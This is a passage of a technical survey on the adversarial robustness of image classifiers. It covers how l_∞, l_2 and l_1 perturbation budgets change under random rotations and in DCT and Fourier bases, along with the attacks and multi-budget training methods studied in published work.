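
The ratio ‖Qw‖₁/‖w‖₂ varies little from one rotation to the next. Its standard deviation approaches √(1 − 3/π), about 0.21, as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the mean ratio is 44.2 and the standard deviation is about half a percent of that.

The l_1 budget needs a separate calculation because its dual norm is the largest coordinate of Qw. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian numbers is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero, so the largest coordinate of Qw is about 3.7/55.4, or 0.067, times the length of w. The two extreme kinds of linear classifier compare as follows, where r is the l_2 radius.

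| Weights in pixels | l_∞ radius, pixel and random basis | l_1 radius, pixel and random basis |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel value only | r and r/44 | r and 15r |
| Equal size on all 3,072 values | r/55 and r/44 | 55r and 15r |

A random rotation shrinks the one-pixel classifier's l_∞ radius by a factor of about 44 and increases the fully dense classifier's radius by about 25%. The effects are so unequal because a random direction is nearly dense.

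After a random rotation, classifiers also rank in nearly the same order under different norms. In a random basis, every two-class linear classifier has an l_∞ radius of about r/44, so two classifiers rank the same way under l_∞ and l_2 unless their l_2 radii differ by less than a percent or two. A reversal like the one between classifiers A and B occurs only in a basis where one of the weight vectors is unusually sparse, as B's is in the Hadamard basis.

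If ε is 8/255, a typical corner of the rotated cube of allowed perturbations looks like Gaussian pixel noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Its largest change to any pixel value is about 30/255.

### Bounding every coordinate or only their average size

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai use the √(2d/π) law to compare two attackers on a linear regression. The inputs have d + 1 coordinates. One direction, called the spike, determines the correct label, and the other d directions are nuisance. A predictor built from n training examples also picks up some of the nuisance in those examples, so its weight vector is a multiple of the spike direction plus a perpendicular vector z. Each attacker may move an input only perpendicular to the spike. This keeps the correct label fixed, so any change in the prediction comes from z.

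Suppose first that the root-mean-square change per coordinate is at most δ, which means an l_2 norm of at most δ√d. The best attack runs along z and changes the prediction by δ√d‖z‖₂. Now suppose that no single coordinate may change by more than δ. After a random rotation of the whole problem, Lemma C.1 gives the largest possible change as approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\delta\,\sqrt{d+1}\;\|z\|_2 ,$$

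with a relative error that tends to zero as d grows. The l_∞ attacker thus achieves about 80% of what the root-mean-square attacker does, and Ranade and Sahai conclude that the two have the same order of effect.

The Gaussian argument above gives the l_1 norm of the rotated z, and duality then gives the upper bound δ‖Qz‖₁ on the attack. The perturbation that would reach this bound, δ sgn(Qz), may have a small component along the spike, which would change the correct label, so the proof subtracts that component. This does not change the prediction error the attacker causes, because z is orthogonal to the spike, and it barely changes the l_∞ norm, because the random rotation has spread the spike direction thinly over all the coordinates.

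Before the rotation, the l_1 norm of z can depend heavily on how the nuisance aligns with the axes. Ranade and Sahai note that arranging the nuisance in special blocks can raise or lower this norm. Suppose there are 50,000 nuisance coordinates and a predictor weights 100 training examples equally. If each example's nuisance lies on a different single coordinate, z has 100 entries of equal size and its l_1 norm is 10 times its length. If each example's nuisance evenly fills its own block of 500 coordinates, the l_1 norm of z is 224 times its length. A random rotation brings both ratios to about 178.

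This sensitivity barely affects the average error on random test inputs. They have unit variance in each nuisance direction, so a z of length 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, compared with a label variance of 1. But an l_∞ attacker with δ = 0.1 in the randomly rotated coordinates can shift the prediction by about 1.8.

### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Some indirect evidence about neural networks comes from experiments that restrict the attacker to part of the input space. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random subspace V of the input space X and ran 16 steps of PGD inside it. In most experiments, V consisted of all changes to a random selection of pixel values.

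An attacker with fewer dimensions needs a larger budget. For l_∞ and l_2 bounds, Godfrey and colleagues found that the success rate depends almost entirely on the single quantity

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

An attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the perturbation budget under an l_∞ bound, and about 3.2 times under an l_2 bound, to succeed as often as one who can change them all.

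If an attacker can change only some of a linear classifier's input coordinates, the radius is the score divided by the l_q norm of the weights on those coordinates. A random selection of coordinates keeps, on average, a fraction dim V/dim X of the sum of the |w_i|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the factor in the formula.

That average is the same for sparse and dense weights, but the experiments also give some evidence about sparsity. If a network's decision depended on one pixel value, an attacker who controlled a random tenth of the values would have a one-in-ten chance of controlling that one, and would then need no extra budget. Controlling fewer values would lower the maximum success rate, and a larger budget could not make up for it. In all three networks, the success curves nearly coincide once the budget is rescaled, which suggests that the gradients are spread over many pixel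 values.

Uniformly random subspaces, which favour no set of axes, would test the role of the pixel basis more directly. Godfrey and colleagues tried them only on MNIST and only with an l_2 bound, so there is no l_∞ comparison for these subspaces. Under l_2, the results resembled those for random pixel values. The linear model predicts this because both kinds of subspace keep the same average share of the gradient's squared length.

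Under l_∞ the linear model predicts a difference. Let k be the dimension of the subspace and d that of the whole input. With the bound on k random pixel values, the attacker's average gain is εk‖w‖₁/d. With the bound on k coordinates of a random basis, the gain is about εk√(2/(πd))‖w‖₂. Both gains grow in proportion to k, so the scaling formula would hold in either case. Dividing the random-basis gain by the pixel gain gives

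$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1},$$

which is also the factor by which a random rotation changes the attacker's gain in the full input space. An l_∞ experiment with both kinds of subspace would therefore measure how much the pixel basis matters for a given network.

The formula breaks down for l_1 bounds, where 1/q is zero, because it implies that the number of available dimensions makes no difference. An l_1 attacker on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. If the attacker can change only a random subset of coordinates, the required budget grows by the ratio of the largest weight overall to the largest in the subset. Godfrey and colleagues estimate this ratio by treating the weights as Gaussian. For MNIST's 784 pixels, their estimate implies that an attacker with a tenth of the pixels needs only about 1.3 times the budget of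 an attacker with all of them.

The estimate fits the MNIST results reasonably well in the lowest dimensions but overcorrects in somewhat higher ones. The attack may also be at fault. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success fell at the largest l_1 budgets, which cannot happen with a perfect attack because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Stepping along only the largest gradient coordinate is correct for a linear model, but it changes at most 16 coordinates in 16 steps, and it failed on ImageNet.

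### How sparse network gradients are in pixels

To first order, a random rotation multiplies the l_∞ radius by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/√(2d/π), where g is the gradient in the pixel basis and d is the input dimension. The radius in the pixel basis therefore differs from the radius in a typical basis to the extent that gradients are sparser or denser in pixels than a random direction.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, report a measure from which one can work out this ratio. The Hoyer index of a vector g with d coordinates is

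$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

It is 0 when all coordinates have the same absolute value and 1 when only one is nonzero. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions scores about 0.21. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The first column of figures below gives their results, and the other two follow from the formulas above.

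| Training | Hoyer index | Average l_1 norm divided by l_2 norm | Estimated change in l_∞ radius after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 48.9 | +11% |
| Adversarial, l_∞ | 0.20 | 44.5 | +1% |
| Total variation, l_∞ | 0.22 | 43.5 | −2% |

Total-variation training is closely related to adversarial training. It adds a penalty for how far the network's output can move in the harmful direction within the perturbation budget.

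These effects are small next to the possible factor of 44. Ordinary training left the gradients denser in pixels than a random direction, and adversarial training made them about as sparse as one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that gradient coordinates behave like uncorrelated random numbers. If this means Gaussian noise, the figure for ordinary training does not quite fit, although those networks were convolutional. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* provides further indirect evidence for typical directions. It estimates robustness to random noise by assuming that decision boundaries are randomly oriented, and the estimate came very close to the measured values.

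Adversarial training can favour particular axes. Lunk and colleagues study two-layer networks under total-variation training with a penalty on large weights. They prove that as the data and the number of hidden units grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable average loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. For an l_∞ budget, this favours gradients that are sparse in the coordinates used to state the budget, just as it favours sparse weights in a linear classifier.

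In a two-dimensional illustration, labels inside a central square were assigned by coin flip, so the data do not determine the boundary there. Training with an l_∞ budget produced stretches of boundary parallel to the axes, while training with an l_2 budget produced a roughly diagonal one. If the l_∞ budget is applied in basis Q, the boundary should line up with the rotated axes.

Larger networks show the same tendency. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the Hoyer index was higher when the l_∞ training budget was larger. On CIFAR-10, training with l_2 budgets left the index almost unchanged or slightly lower. So a network trained against l_∞ changes to pixels has gradients partly fitted to the pixel axes, and they fit the axes of a randomly rotated test budget less well.

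Gradients can become much more concentrated when training goes wrong. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, study adversarial training that uses a single gradient step in place of PGD. With l_∞ budgets, such training can suddenly produce a network that resists single-step attacks but fails against attacks with many steps. They track the participation ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which measures how many coordinates effectively contribute to the gradient and is about 0.64d for a random direction. On CIFAR-10, it drops sharply when this failure occurs. To first order, a random rotation would then reduce the network's l_∞ radius, but the first-order estimate is least reliable for networks that resist only single-step attacks.

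A gradient can have a Hoyer index near 0.21 without being random. One example is a single cosine pattern that varies both across and down the image and is identical in all three colour channels. For most frequencies, its l_1 norm in pixels is about 45 times its l_2 norm, almost the same as for a random direction, so a random rotation would change the l_∞ radius by only about 2%. In the DCT basis, the same gradient has three nonzero coordinates, one per channel, and the radius is about 26 times larger than in pixels.

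## Image networks trained against pixel changes and against cosine-coefficient changes

A random rotation would barely change the estimated l_∞ radius of the CIFAR-10 networks above, but the DCT might change it more, because photographs are sparse in the DCT basis and a network's gradient may be too. Awasthi and colleagues adversarially trained one ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, against l_∞ changes to pixels and another against l_∞ changes to DCT coefficients. When they attacked both networks in both bases, each was much less robust in the basis it had not been trained in.

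### Attacking the coefficients

To attack an image x in the DCT basis, the attacker computes its coefficients Qx, adds a perturbation η to them, transforms the result back into pixels and clips every pixel value that has left the valid range:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(Q^{\mathsf T}(Qx+\eta)\big),\qquad \|\eta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

PGD finds η in the usual way, using gradients with respect to the coefficients. The clipping is needed because changing the coefficients can make pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

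The l_∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.06, or about 15/255, in both bases. If the DCT is orthonormal, this radius permits very different changes in the two bases. The DCT attacker could then barely alter a channel's overall brightness but could turn a single black pixel white.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under pixel l_∞ attack | Under DCT l_∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ on pixels | 80.24% | 44.02% | 27.30% |
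| l_∞ on DCT coefficients | 74.92% | 11.80% | 51.92% |

The pixel-trained network leads by 32 points under one attack and trails by 25 under the other. Classifiers A and B showed the same reversal, but here it occurs in trained networks and with a basis that engineers use. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error is about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain either gap.

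When the attack moves to the other basis, the pixel-trained network loses 17 points and the DCT-trained network loses 40. This may be because training against an l_∞ budget on coefficients penalises the dual norm, l_1, of the gradient in the DCT basis, which favours sparse gradients. The DCT-trained network may then rely on a few cosine patterns, whose coefficients a pixel attacker can change by a large amount. This explanation is an inference from the linear theory, and measuring both networks' gradients in both bases would test it.

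A radius of 0.06 is not the same amount of change in the two bases, so the scores of 51.92% and 44.02% do not show that DCT robustness is easier to achieve. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) warned about comparisons at a single radius in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five types of attack, including an l_∞ bound on the DCT coefficients that JPEG uses, and tested every network at a range of radii. When they deliberately cut the ranges so that some attacks had weaker settings than others, the l_1 and elastic-deformation attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. The table above shows a drop from one basis to the other at radius 0.06, but how large it would be at 0.03 or 0.1 is an open question.

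### Training against several budgets at once

If the attacker can choose the basis, accuracy is at most 27.30% for the pixel-trained network and at most 11.80% for the DCT-trained one. Now suppose the defender picks one of the two at random for each image, choosing the pixel-trained network 71% of the time, and the attacker knows which was picked before attacking. Expected accuracy is then 34.5% against attacks in either basis, which is higher than either network's worst score.

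Awasthi and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. Let S₁, …, S_k be the budgets to resist. In their largest experiments k is 6: the l_∞, l_2 and l_1 norms, each in pixels and in DCT coefficients. The aim is to make the worst of the k adversarial losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{1\le i\le k} L_i(\theta),\qquad L_i(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

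The multiplicative-weights method treats this as a repeated game. Each budget starts with the same weight. In every round, the trainer looks for parameters that make the weighted sum of the k losses small. The method then multiplies the weight of budget i by exp(ηL_i), with η now a small learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Budgets that still cause high losses gain weight, so the next round of training concentrates on them.

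Awasthi and colleagues prove a guarantee for their algorithm, and it covers several l_p norms in one basis just as well as several bases. The standard argument for methods of this kind shows why the basis is irrelevant. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and let V be the best achievable worst-case loss. Whatever the weights, some choice of parameters keeps the weighted loss at V or below, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If the trainer comes within γ of the best weighted loss in every round, then after T rounds, with a suitable η,

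$$\max_i\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;V+\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2T}} .$$

For six budgets and 1,000 rounds, the last term is 0.03. Nothing in the argument uses the shape of the budgets.

The bound is weakest in its γ term, because nobody knows how close gradient descent comes to the best parameters of a ResNet-50, and PGD only estimates the inner maximum. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the method's design than for guaranteeing the performance of any trained network. It also applies to a network picked at random from the T networks, not to the last one. In practice one combines a few models. For a combination of three, the paper reports the same figures as an average of the networks' weights in one table and as an ensemble in another, and only the ensemble is close to what the theory describes.

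On CIFAR-10, the resulting model has a union score of 36.18%, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly under all six attacks. A network's union score cannot exceed its lowest score on any single attack, so the gain over the pixel-trained network is at least 9 points. The union score is stricter than the training objective. If six attacks each fooled a different tenth of the images, every separate score would be 90%, but the union score would be 40%.

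The results date from 2020, and the main tables use attacks without restarts. In an appendix, 20 random restarts per attack lower the union score to 34.63%. A full update of the weights requires computing the loss under every budget, so six budgets take roughly six times as many attacks as one. Awasthi and colleagues derive a more efficient practical version from the theoretical algorithm.

### An l_2 test of the theory

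The l_2 budget is the same set in pixels and in DCT coefficients, so a network's two l_2 scores should agree. The scores for three norms in two bases include both, so this can be checked without a new experiment. For the multiplicative-weights models, the two scores agree on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

| Data, l_2 radius and restarts | Accuracy, pixel l_2 attack | Accuracy, DCT l_2 attack |
|---|---|---|
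| CIFAR-10, 0.1, none | 71.27% | 71.24% |
| MNIST, 1, none | 71.77% | 84.46% |
| MNIST, 1, 20 | 63.47% | 79.50% |

The CIFAR-10 difference is three images in 10,000. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the radius of 0.1 is a fifth of the usual l_2 bound of 0.5, and at such a small radius the quality of the attack makes little difference to the result.

On MNIST the gap is 13 points, or 16 with restarts. One possible cause is a DCT that is not scaled to preserve length. If the code stretched the coefficients, a radius of 1 would allow a smaller change in pixels. This would inflate the DCT score, which is the higher of the two. The agreement on CIFAR-10 is evidence against this explanation if both experiments use the same transform, but it is weak evidence because the radius there is small.

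If the transform is orthonormal, imperfect attacks must explain the difference between the two scores. In that case, the DCT attack could have used every perturbation the pixel attack found, so the true l_2 robust accuracy is at most 63.47% in both bases, and the DCT attack missed a working perturbation on at least 16% of the test images. Restarts lowered the pixel score by 8 points and the DCT score by 5, so neither attack had come close to finding all the vulnerable images in a single run.

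Clipping probably contributes, because it can weaken an inexact attack. An exact attack would still give equal scores, since the set of valid images within l_2 distance ε of x is the same whichever coordinates are used. Suppose one pixel is black at 0 and another is grey at 0.5, and the loss rises equally fast when the first gets darker and the second gets brighter. The best l_2 step that ignores the pixel range changes each pixel by 0.71ε. Clipping then cancels the change to the black pixel and leaves 0.71ε of useful change, although the attacker could have changed the grey pixel by the full ε. An attack that clips after every small step can recover nearly all of this shortfall, because each new step can use the length that clipping has freed. An attack that keeps the unclipped coefficients, and clips only the image it passes to the network, continues to count the cancelled change against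 its budget.

Most of an MNIST image is exactly black, so this waste could be large for MNIST. CIFAR-10 photographs have fewer pixels at the ends of the range, and a radius of 0.1 rarely pushes a pixel outside that range. This difference fits the pattern in the table.

Other work documents the mechanism but does not settle this case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that projecting onto an l_2 ball and then clipping generally does not give the nearest valid point, whereas the same procedure with an l_∞ ball in pixel coordinates does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a related problem that arises when clipping is part of the function being optimised. An attack can push a pixel far past the limit and get stuck, because small changes to that pixel no longer affect the loss. The paper avoids this by writing each pixel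 as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which keeps the pixel within range.

Training may have made the gap worse. If the DCT l_2 attack used in training missed the same perturbations, the network could have learned to defeat that attack without becoming robust to them. All of this is inference. A test that needs little compute would be to start the DCT attack from the perturbations that the pixel attack found and check their length in both bases.

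### Clipping and the l_∞ and l_1 budgets

For the other norms, the pixel range does more than hinder the search. It limits images to a cube aligned with the pixel axes, and this cube stays fixed when the budget is rotated.

Clipping pixels to their valid range can push a perturbation outside an l_∞ bound on other coordinates, although it never breaks an l_∞ bound on the pixels themselves, since it can only shrink each pixel change. Under the earlier four-dimensional Hadamard matrix, for example, the pixel change (ε, ε, ε, −ε) has coordinates (ε, ε, ε, −ε), all within the bound. If the fourth pixel is already black, clipping turns the change into (ε, ε, ε, 0), whose first Hadamard coordinate is 1.5ε. An attack that bounds the coefficients and then clips, as Awasthi and colleagues describe, may therefore reach images that a strict bound on the final coefficients would exclude. Clipping never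 breaks an l_2 bound, because it can only shorten a perturbation.

The mismatch is largest for the l_1 budget, whose radius on CIFAR-10 is 7.84. No pixel entry can change by more than 1, so an attacker using the full radius must spread it over at least eight entries. In the DCT basis, the attacker can put all of it into one coefficient. If that coefficient is the one for the flat pattern of a colour channel, every pixel in that channel can brighten by 0.245, about a quarter of the full range, provided no value goes above 1.

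*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) analyzes how the pixel range affects l_1 attacks on pixels. The steepest step changes a single entry if the range is ignored, but the paper proves that, with the range included, the steepest step for a uniformly random image changes on average at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2 entries, which is 12 at this radius. It also shows that projecting onto the l_1 ball and then clipping prevents the attacker from using part of the budget, and that the exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute. SLIDE, which Awasthi and colleagues chose for their l_1 tests, used the approximation. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the exact projection made SLIDE slightly stronger, and their own attack was stronger still. The l_1 scores from 2020 and the union score are therefore probably too high.

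### Later work with more than one basis

Most later methods that use the DCT change something other than the basis of the bound. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) kept an l_∞ bound on pixels and restricted the attacker to chosen DCT frequencies. They trained 64 networks per data set, each against a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. The networks did best at the frequency they had trained on, and training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range than training on low ones. The restriction is slightly inexact, since taking the signs of a low-frequency gradient in pixels creates some high-frequency content.

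Which frequencies work best for an attack also depends on the data set. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary networks and low-frequency attacks against adversarially trained ones. Maiya and colleagues found no such switch on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 numbers from 2020 may not hold for larger photographs.

A result from medical imaging seems to contradict the lopsided losses above. In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to outline organs in three-dimensional scans. Their attack rounds DCT coefficients, as JPEG compression does, but chooses the rounding to cause errors. It is limited by a cap on the coarseness of the rounding instead of an l_p bound. They scored networks by the Dice measure, the overlap between predicted and true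 outlines. A network trained with PGD on voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, scored 65.5 under voxel attack and 42.5 under the DCT attack. The network trained against the DCT attack scored almost as high under voxel attack, at 64.8, and scored 66.3 under the DCT attack.

Part of this may be because the voxel attack is mild. With a radius of 4/255, PGD only lowers the score of an undefended network of the same design from 74.3 to 62.7, which leaves little room for DCT training to reduce voxel robustness. Hanif and colleagues also train on both attacked and unaltered scans, with a penalty when the outputs for the two differ. Their result is good evidence that DCT training can coexist with voxel robustness, but it does not isolate the effect of the basis.

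Research in 2025 and 2026 on resisting several attacks has mostly varied the norm or the kind of attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union score of 18.23% for l_1, l_2 and l_∞ attacks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods, all in the same basis. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes a JPEG attack among a dozen others. A network trained against l_2 changes scored 67.5% under the JPEG attack and 7.6% under the pixel l_∞ attack, while one trained against l_∞ changes scored 65.4% and 58.4%. At those settings, robustness from l_2 training transferred far better to the JPEG attack than to the pixel l_∞ attack, though the radii of such different attacks have no common scale.

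*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents the recent method most similar to the multiplicative-weights method. It fine-tunes a network against 21 attacks, including the three pixel norms, JPEG and Gabor patterns (striped patches of limited extent), but runs only one attack per training step. The method favours attacks whose losses have recently been falling and which have not raised the losses under other attacks, with a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried. Fine-tuning took about 2,400 seconds, compared with 47,000 for averaging over all 21 attacks at every step.

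On CIFAR-10, the weighted average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing attacks at random reached 51.4%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from running one attack at a time, rather than from how the attack is chosen. Unlike the multiplicative-weights objective, the average that Wang and colleagues optimise can hide a severe weakness to one attack.

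A defence can also use frequency coordinates inside the network. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) first predicts which type of attack an image has suffered, then processes the image with frequency filters learned for that type. On CIFAR-100, it scores 13.6% under a pixel l_∞ attack and 37.4% under a colour-shifting attack. One earlier method scored 25.5% and 2.9% on these attacks, and another scored 4.7% and 30.3%. TaFD is more balanced, but its l_∞ score is only about half that of training against l_∞ alone.

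*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a new kind of budget. It describes images by a Gabor frame, a set of localised wave patterns that outnumber the image's pixel values and so cannot form an orthonormal basis. The budget limits a weighted l_2 norm of the frame coefficients. In pixel space it is an ellipsoid, so unlike an ordinary l_2 budget it allows larger changes in some directions than in others. Against the network used to construct them, the attacks succeed about as often as AutoAttack, the standard set of pixel attacks. On ImageNet networks from RobustBench, perturbations built for one network also worked on another 63.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack.

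That comparison depends on how one matches the budgets. Kouni and colleagues give the ellipsoid the same volume as the pixel l_∞ cube. In 3,072 dimensions, an l_2 ball with the volume of the 8/255 cube has a radius of 0.84, well above the usual 0.5. Matching volumes can therefore give the rounder shape an advantage, which may account for some of the extra success. Kouni and colleagues propose using their budget for adversarial training but leave that to future work.

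## Fourier budgets and the built-in robustness of linear convolutional networks

Awasthi and colleagues made a network robust to changes in cosine coefficients by attacking those coefficients throughout training. Some linear networks become robust in a frequency basis through ordinary training, without attacks, because they use convolution, which applies the same weights at every position of the input.

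### Why convolution leads to few frequencies

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works out which classifier such a network learns. The simplest network in the paper has two layers. The first convolves the input x with a filter u of the same length, wrapping around at the ends. The second sums the results with weights v. Both layers are linear, so the score is w·x for a single weight vector w that depends on u and v.

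A linear convolutional network can produce any w with a suitable choice of u and v. So can a fully connected linear network, which has a separate weight for every connection. Both architectures can therefore represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent finds different ones.

Suppose that some w classifies every training input correctly, and that training minimises the sum of the exponential losses exp(−y w·x). The loss can approach zero only if w grows without limit, so the outcome of training is the direction in which w grows. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, this is the direction of the support vector machine, the classifier with the smallest l_2 norm. For the two-layer convolutional network, it is the direction of the solution to

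$$\min_w\ \|\hat w\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where ŵ is the vector of Fourier coefficients of w, scaled to preserve length. The l_1 norm tends to favour sparse vectors, so the classifier tends to rely on few frequencies.

The reason is that convolution in pixels is multiplication in Fourier coefficients. The magnitude of each coefficient of w is the product of two numbers, one from each layer:

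$$|\hat w_k|=|\hat u_k|\,|\hat v_k|.$$

Gradient descent on networks of this kind tends towards parameters with a small sum of squares for the margin they achieve. Each Fourier coefficient of w is a product of two factors, and the smallest sum of squares that gives a coefficient of magnitude c is 2c, reached when both factors have magnitude √c. Summing over all frequencies gives a minimum of 2‖ŵ‖₁. In a fully connected network, the corresponding minimum depends only on the l_2 norm of w, which is the same in every orthonormal basis.

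The theorem holds for almost all separable training sets and almost all starting points if the steps are small enough. It assumes that the loss tends to zero and that the parameters converge to a direction that separates the data. It also assumes that the direction of the loss gradient with respect to w converges, as do the phases of the Fourier coefficients. The network must have a single output and full-width filters. Gunasekar and colleagues expect similar behaviour when the convolution pads the edges with zeros instead of wrapping round, but they note that the short filters of practical networks can change the result.

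### From a small Fourier norm to a large Fourier radius

Faghri and colleagues noticed what this means for robustness. A linear classifier's radius is its score divided by the dual norm of its weights in the basis of the budget, so the Fourier-l_∞ radius of a correctly classified training input is

$$\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|\hat w\|_1}.$$

Minimizing the dual norm is equivalent to maximizing robustness, so the classifier with the smallest ‖ŵ‖₁ withstands the largest Fourier-l_∞ budget on all training inputs at once. Under the conditions of the theorem, a two-layer linear convolutional network therefore converges to a linear classifier that is maximally robust to Fourier-l_∞ perturbations of its training data (their Corollary 2).

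"Maximally" means compared with other linear classifiers. The radius may still be tiny if the training set contains two similar inputs with different labels.

The four-dimensional training set used earlier consists of x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) with label 1 and −x with label −1. The Fourier coefficients of x have magnitudes 0.4, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.07. Putting all the weight on the largest coefficient, that of the flat pattern, minimizes ‖ŵ‖₁ and gives classifier B.

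| Classifier | Fourier-l_∞ radius | l_2 radius | Pixel l_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network (B) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fully connected network | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Most robust to pixel l_∞ changes (A) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With more layers the guarantee weakens. In a network of L layers, each Fourier coefficient of w is a product of L numbers, and the cheapest way to reach magnitude c costs L c^{2/L}. Training then favours a small value of

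$$\sum_k |\hat w_k|^{2/L},$$

which pushes towards sparsity more strongly as L grows. For three or more layers this quantity is not convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that gradient descent reaches a stationary point, where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement.

In the example, every single-frequency classifier satisfies the condition for a stationary point. One of these has weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and a Fourier-l_∞ radius of 0.1. The theorem therefore does not rule out a three-layer network ending up a quarter as robust as the two-layer one, which is why Corollary 2 covers only two layers.

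### The Fourier-l_∞ attack

To measure this kind of robustness, Faghri and colleagues designed an attack whose only limit is a Fourier-l_∞ budget. One step goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Take its Fourier transform ĝ.
3. Divide each coefficient by its own magnitude and multiply by the step size, which for a single-step attack is ε:

$$\hat\delta_k=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g_k}{|\hat g_k|}.$$

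4. Transform back to pixels and add the result to the image.

A multi-step attack also needs a projection, which shrinks any coefficient of the total perturbation with magnitude above ε back to magnitude ε without changing its phase.

The third step divides by the magnitude, where an ordinary l_∞ attack takes the sign. The two operations are the same for real numbers, but a Fourier coefficient is complex, and the bound confines it to a disc of radius ε. The loss rises fastest at the point on the disc's edge in the direction of ĝ_k. Taking the signs of the real and imaginary parts separately would allow only four directions, and the result would have magnitude √2 ε, which exceeds the budget. Scaled down to magnitude ε, it would achieve about 10% less first-order gain on average than the third step does, if all phases are equally common.

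Dividing by the magnitude also keeps the image real. The Fourier coefficients of a real vector come in conjugate pairs, with equal magnitudes and opposite phases. Dividing both members of a pair by their shared magnitude leaves them conjugate, so the inverse transform returns real pixel values, apart from imaginary parts caused by rounding, which the attacker discards.

The attacker can also set a different ε for each frequency, and can confine the attack to a band by setting ε to zero at all other frequencies.

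### Synthetic data and RobustBench networks

Faghri and colleagues first tested the corollary on data that suit it. They drew 100-dimensional inputs from a Gaussian distribution, labelled them with a random linear rule, and varied the number of training examples from 100 down to about three. For each trained classifier, they searched for the largest ε at which the attack caused no training errors. The two-layer convolutional network converged slowly but came close to the optimum computed by a convex solver, with a small gap possibly because training stopped too early. A linear classifier trained with an explicit penalty on ‖ŵ‖₁ did about as well as the solver's solution.

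In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained linear and nonlinear networks on five image datasets, using the gradient in place of w for the nonlinear ones. With full-width filters, the l_1 norm of the Fourier coefficients changed with depth, while the l_2 norm for fully connected networks did not. The adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern. These results fit the theory, but they concern how norms vary with depth and do not establish that any nonlinear network is maximally robust to a Fourier budget.

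Faghri and colleagues then attacked about 25 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Some had been adversarially trained with pixel l_∞ or l_2 budgets, and others had been trained for robustness to ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. For each network, they recorded the largest Fourier-l_∞ bound that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. This bound was about as large for the corruption-trained networks as for the adversarially trained ones. At ε = 20/255, every network's accuracy was almost zero.

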